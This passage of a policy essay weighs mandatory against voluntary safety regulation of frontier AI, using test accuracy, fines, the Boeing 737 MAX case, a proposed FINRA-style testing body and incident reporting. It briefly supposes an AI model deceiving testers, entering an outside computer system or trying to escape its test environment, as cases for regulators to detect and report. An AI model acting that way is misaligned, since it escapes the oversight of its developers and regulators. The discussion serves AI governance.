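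If release depended on an immature test, the test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of the models it held back would be safe. It would also pass one dangerous model, whose developer could then advertise the official result.

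Nguyen and colleagues don't conclude that governments should wait. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and would also say plainly that early results are provisional. But auditors checked processes under Responsible Care, and this had no measurable benefit. A safer first step may be to require developers to run tests, give outside testers access and report the results, without yet setting a pass mark. The rule has to require testing, because requiring only disclosure can discourage developers from testing.

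A rule that works well at first may stop working later. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated. If developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the American state laws will no longer cover it.

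Legislators can leave such details to officials, who can revise them faster, as the US road safety regulator did with its crash-reporting order. But officials can loosen a flexible rule just as quickly, and that regulator did so in 2025.

Delaying a mandate also doesn't stop the government from intervening. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that without a suitable law, officials use laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

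### Costs for small firms, and firms that leave

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Fixed compliance costs could have this effect because they take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $20 billion.

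Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that a mandate can concentrate a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

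The state AI laws protect small companies by placing most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company that trains a dangerous model is also exempt from those duties.

Developers might also move to another jurisdiction. Koonin argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that no single jurisdiction can control which AI capabilities exist, because researchers publish their knowledge and anyone can buy the computing power. He thinks people who call for "regulating AI" make controls on development sound as practical as controls on use.

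A government can weaken the incentive to relocate by attaching duties to sales instead of to a company's location. A developer that leaves California for Singapore still has to obey the EU's AI Act if it sells in Europe. It could stop selling there instead, and companies occasionally withhold individual products from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

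Companies lose more by leaving a market if other markets share its rule. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require pre-deployment testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. The British government also hopes to form a regulatory coalition during its G20 presidency, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). But Koonin's objection still holds for models that nobody sells, such as those a government builds for its army or a company uses only internally.

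### Boeing's 737 MAX

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without corruption, because the agency relies on the industry for information and expertise.

Airliners face one of the strictest mandates, since no airline can fly a new design until the FAA approves it. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft still crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

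The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it authorise some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays and promotes the employees who check its designs for the FAA.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The final report of the House transportation committee, in September 2020, blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee also found that:

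- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.
- In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
- After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying.

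Delegation wasn't the only cause. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance.

The case still shows that the value of a legally required check depends on the checker's independence and knowledge. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually, banned interference with their work and made manufacturers disclose more about critical systems. It kept certification mandatory, which was sensible because flying under the same regime is extremely safe. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the MAX before the FAA did, so having more than one regulator offers some protection when one is too close to its industry.

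### Box-ticking and lost candour

A company may satisfy a mandate on paper without becoming safer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation of AI could become a "checkbox exercise" unless someone sets measurement standards, tells the right people about failures and makes companies fix them. Voluntary audits have the same problem, so this is mainly an argument about what auditors should do. Paperwork is less likely to satisfy an auditor who tries to break a developer's controls than one who reads the developer's description of them.

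A stronger objection to mandates in particular is that they can make people less candid. A member of INPO's advisory board makes this argument in the Los Angeles Times piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He distinguishes learning about new risks from punishing firms that break rules, and thinks INPO succeeded because it did only the first. Engineers may stop describing their mistakes if every admission can lead to a fine, and aviation regulators had to hand their reporting scheme to NASA for that reason.

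But he also says that firms regulate themselves partly because they fear government intervention, and that the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. So his argument requires a body that can punish firms, separate from the one that collects their admissions.

### Can a fine deter an early release?

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is up to $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. If the company sees a 20% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost of that fine is $120 million.

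Suppose this company is deciding whether to skip 30 days of required testing, and each day of earlier release adds $10 million to its profit. Skipping the tests would gain it $300 million, so the fine doesn't deter it. To deter the company, the fine would have to be more than 50% likely or, at a 20% chance, larger than $1.5 billion. The table compares some other penalties, assuming that a suspension costs the company $20 million of profit a day.

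| Penalty | Cost if imposed | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | 20% | $0.2 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | 20% | $120 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, with better detection | $600 million | 60% | $360 million |
| Suspension from the market for 90 days | $1.8 billion | 20% | $360 million |
| The same suspension, if officials hesitate to use it | $1.8 billion | 2% | $36 million |

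The Californian fine is about what this company earns by releasing half an hour earlier, though the example leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which also deter companies. Fines also often arrive years later, and a developer that expects to dominate the market by then may treat one as a business expense.

Control of market access can also remove the reason to cheat. If a model can't go on sale until its tests are finished, the developer gains no time by skipping them. Boeing's losses show how much access is worth. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost more than $18 billion. The criminal penalty in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department was much smaller, at $243.6 million.

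The last row shows the problem with relying on a penalty as severe as suspension. Hospitals and banks may depend on a model by the time officials want to suspend it, so a developer may reasonably bet that officials won't do it. A regulator also needs milder penalties that it can use often.

### Penalties that escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a pyramid of penalties. An AI regulator could use it as follows:

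1. It finds that a developer has skipped a test and tries to persuade it to run the test.
2. If that fails, it issues a formal warning.
3. It then imposes a fine, and prosecutes if the developer still refuses.
4. As a last resort, it suspends the developer's licence or revokes it.

The regulator returns to milder measures when the developer cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite expect most cases to end with mild measures because firms know that the regulator can impose severe ones. This preserves some candour, since a firm that admits a mistake early can expect a conversation instead of a prosecution.

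They also propose *enforced self-regulation*, in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking them is an offence. This helps keep rules from going out of date, because the company can propose an update. California's SB 53 follows most of this design, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a company's framework. To limit regulatory capture, they would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue if the regulator doesn't act.

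Escalation works only if a regulator can safely be lenient first. This approach suits late paperwork, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might do irreversible harm before the regulator takes the second step. For such risks, officials would need the power to stop a release immediately.

### A FINRA for AI

American brokers fund and help run their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It differs from a trade association because brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion ends most of a brokerage's business. Lawfare recommends the model as an answer to AI's collective action problem because nobody can free-ride by staying out.

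On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous hacking and biological capabilities and for deception. Once its tests had proved reliable, every model, wherever it came from, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The industry would fund the body, but independent experts would hold most of the board's seats.

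This sequence answers the objection about immature tests, because officials can see whether the tests work before making them compulsory. It also lets a technical body update the tests without new legislation. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* considers self-regulation more politically acceptable than a state regulator of the kind California first proposed in SB 1047.

The proposal quickly won support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the proposal's supporters, while Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that the SEC would oversee. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

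Since then the plan has lost the features that make FINRA strong. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A body without that oversight or compulsory membership would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA, though it might test models more expertly.

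Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even the public members of FINRA's board can develop conflicts of interest.

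The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but called for a precise timetable for making it mandatory. That is a reasonable request, because a developer that dislikes the tests can always say they are still unproven.

### Verifiers that developers don't choose

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that pay their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose separating three jobs. Neutral funders would pay for defining "safe", AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would carry out the tests. Multi-year agreements would link the companies' funding to evaluators' access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

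An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found that auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

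This is the best evidence that a mandate can avoid both capture and box-ticking. It supports the FRONTIER Act's proposal to license verifiers, but only if developers can't choose the most lenient one. Gujarat's auditors, however, measured known pollutants with established instruments. AI verifiers have no such instruments, and most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. Anyone who holds every developer's unreleased models would also be a prime target for spies.

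### Conditions on government purchases

A government can refuse to buy AI from developers that don't meet a safety standard. This is quicker than passing a law, and it places no burden on small companies that don't sell to the government. The National Institutes of Health used a similar condition on grants to maintain safeguards for recombinant DNA research.

Biologists depended heavily on those grants, but AI developers have many other customers. If a company with $20 billion in revenue earns $400 million from government contracts, refusing the condition costs it at most 2% of its revenue. Contract terms can also change with each administration, and officials could use them to make political demands unrelated to safety. Purchasing conditions therefore work best for a modest request, such as admitting an outside tester, that costs the company less than the contract is worth.

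### Two channels for incidents

Mandatory reporting can discourage candour, so aviation treats serious events differently from lesser ones. Operators must notify investigators of accidents, while pilots can report smaller errors to NASA and avoid a suspension. A similar scheme for AI could require developers to report within 72 hours if a model entered a computer system outside the company. If the model tried to leave its test environment and failed, staff could report this confidentially to a body with no power to punish them.

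The developer would lose nothing by reporting the failed attempt, and other developers could learn from it before one succeeded. But companies would have a reason to classify serious events as minor, so officials would need to audit those classifications. Protection from punishment also gives developers little reason to report if nobody is punished anyway, and the federal government can't suspend an AI developer as it can a pilot.

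### Why developers ask for binding rules

Several leading developers say they want to be regulated. In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the FAA. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that he wants a federal agency that could block a release, while Hassabis prefers the FINRA model. OpenAI published its own blueprint that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as a proposal for Congress to turn the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into a national one, override the states and strengthen CAISI.

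One reading is that developers want a way out of free riding. In the earlier game between two developers, each earns 6 if both keep the testing standard, but one that breaks it alone earns 8. A law that takes 3 from anyone who breaks the standard reduces that 8 to 5, so neither has a reason to break it. Both then earn 6, and even a selfish developer can sincerely want the penalty to apply to itself. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies made a similar point in a joint statement about the pressure on every company not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

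The other reading is that developers expect rules and want to write them. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's blueprint with an October interview in which Altman asked for a "lighter touch" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Borak's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have pushed for industry-led safety standards in Europe, where binding duties already exist.

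In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, compares the AI companies' plans to Meta's self-governance efforts from 2018, which she thinks were meant to forestall scrutiny. She objects to giving the companies an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together, and wants officials to use existing liability law while Congress considers compulsory testing. She describes Amodei as proposing that companies police themselves, which leaves out his call for an agency that could block his own products.

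Both readings can be true of the same company, so we learn little from its general statements and more from its position on particular clauses. A developer that only wants to prevent free riding should welcome strict penalties and verifiers it doesn't choose, as long as its rivals face them too. It has less reason to insist on overriding stricter state laws, since those would also bind its rivals. OpenAI's record is mixed on this test. It supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside verification of its own safeguards, but its blueprint would stop states from going further than Congress.
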